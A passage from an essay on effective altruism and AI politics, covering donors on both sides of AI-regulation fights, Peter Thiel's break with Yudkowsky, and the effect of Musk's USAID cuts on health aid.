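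An accelerationist who counts future lives therefore has to believe that a pause would barely reduce the risk, or would raise it. The dispute is mostly about facts, as Brennan says of Torres's quarrel with longtermists. It is also partly moral, because Andreessen appeals to the sick people whom AI could cure now, and a ten-year pause would harm them far more than it would harm people in the distant future. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, notes that longtermism can support both warnings about AI and the belief that humanity's future requires AGI.

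Gebru and Torres are therefore right that the two camps share assumptions, but those assumptions do not predict what a believer will want from governments. Technology money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. According to The Stanford Review, Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a political group that funds a campaign committee. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have backed Leading the Future, a rival group that opposes strict state rules on AI. Sacks's complaint about billionaires who pay to influence AI policy also applies to his own side.

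The line between the camps also shifts. In November 2026 Verdon signed the Center for AI Safety's letter against Anthropic, though the centre had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that accelerationists reject.

### Thiel's turn against Yudkowsky

Peter Thiel was an early patron of Yudkowsky's institute, but by 2025 he had become a critic of Yudkowsky. In private lectures in San Francisco that autumn, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples, according to recordings that reached the press.

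Thiel's argument was political as well as religious. He thinks technology has progressed too slowly since the 1970s, and that fear of disaster could persuade people to accept a world government with the power to forbid new inventions. He regards that government as a greater danger than the disasters it would prevent. Bostrom listed permanent global tyranny as an existential risk in 2002, so Thiel still shares part of the old framework. But he gives the risk of tyranny much more weight than the risk from AI, so he opposes the people he once funded.

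Thiel, the first large donor, now campaigns against the cause, which is hard to fit into a story of a coordinated lobby. It fits the sociologists' picture better, since a patron can pay for a community without joining it. His departure did little harm because Tallinn and Moskovitz had long since replaced his money. His reversal also means that we cannot infer what a donor believes today from the early gifts.

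### Musk and foreign aid

In early 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, which set out to cut federal spending. It soon targeted the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), and in early February he boasted on X that he had spent a weekend putting the agency through a wood chipper. In March the government announced it had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes.

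Musk said he was removing waste, and effective altruists had complained for years that much aid achieves little. But effective altruists propose moving money from weak programmes to strong ones. The cuts to American aid also hit malaria control, HIV treatment and drugs against parasitic worms, which are among the cheapest ways to save or improve lives. GiveWell began emergency grants for health programmes that had lost American money. Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save, a charity that Peter Singer founded, set up a fund for the same purpose.

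Private donors could not fill the gap. Singer reports in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026) that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the organisations GiveWell recommends, and that GiveWell expects this money to save more than 340,000 lives. USAID managed roughly $40 billion in 2023. Much of that paid for things other than health, but a tenth of it is still more than GiveWell's donors have given in nearly two decades. Singer also asked how an administration that created a department for efficiency could object to effectiveness.

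Torres could reply that longtermism leads its followers to neglect people alive now, and that Musk, who had praised MacAskill's longtermist book, behaved accordingly. But Musk never justified the cuts that way, and the movement's largest funder still pays for health work in poor countries. The reply also doesn't account for Singer, GiveWell and Giving What We Can, all of them as much a part of effective altruism as any AI safety group.
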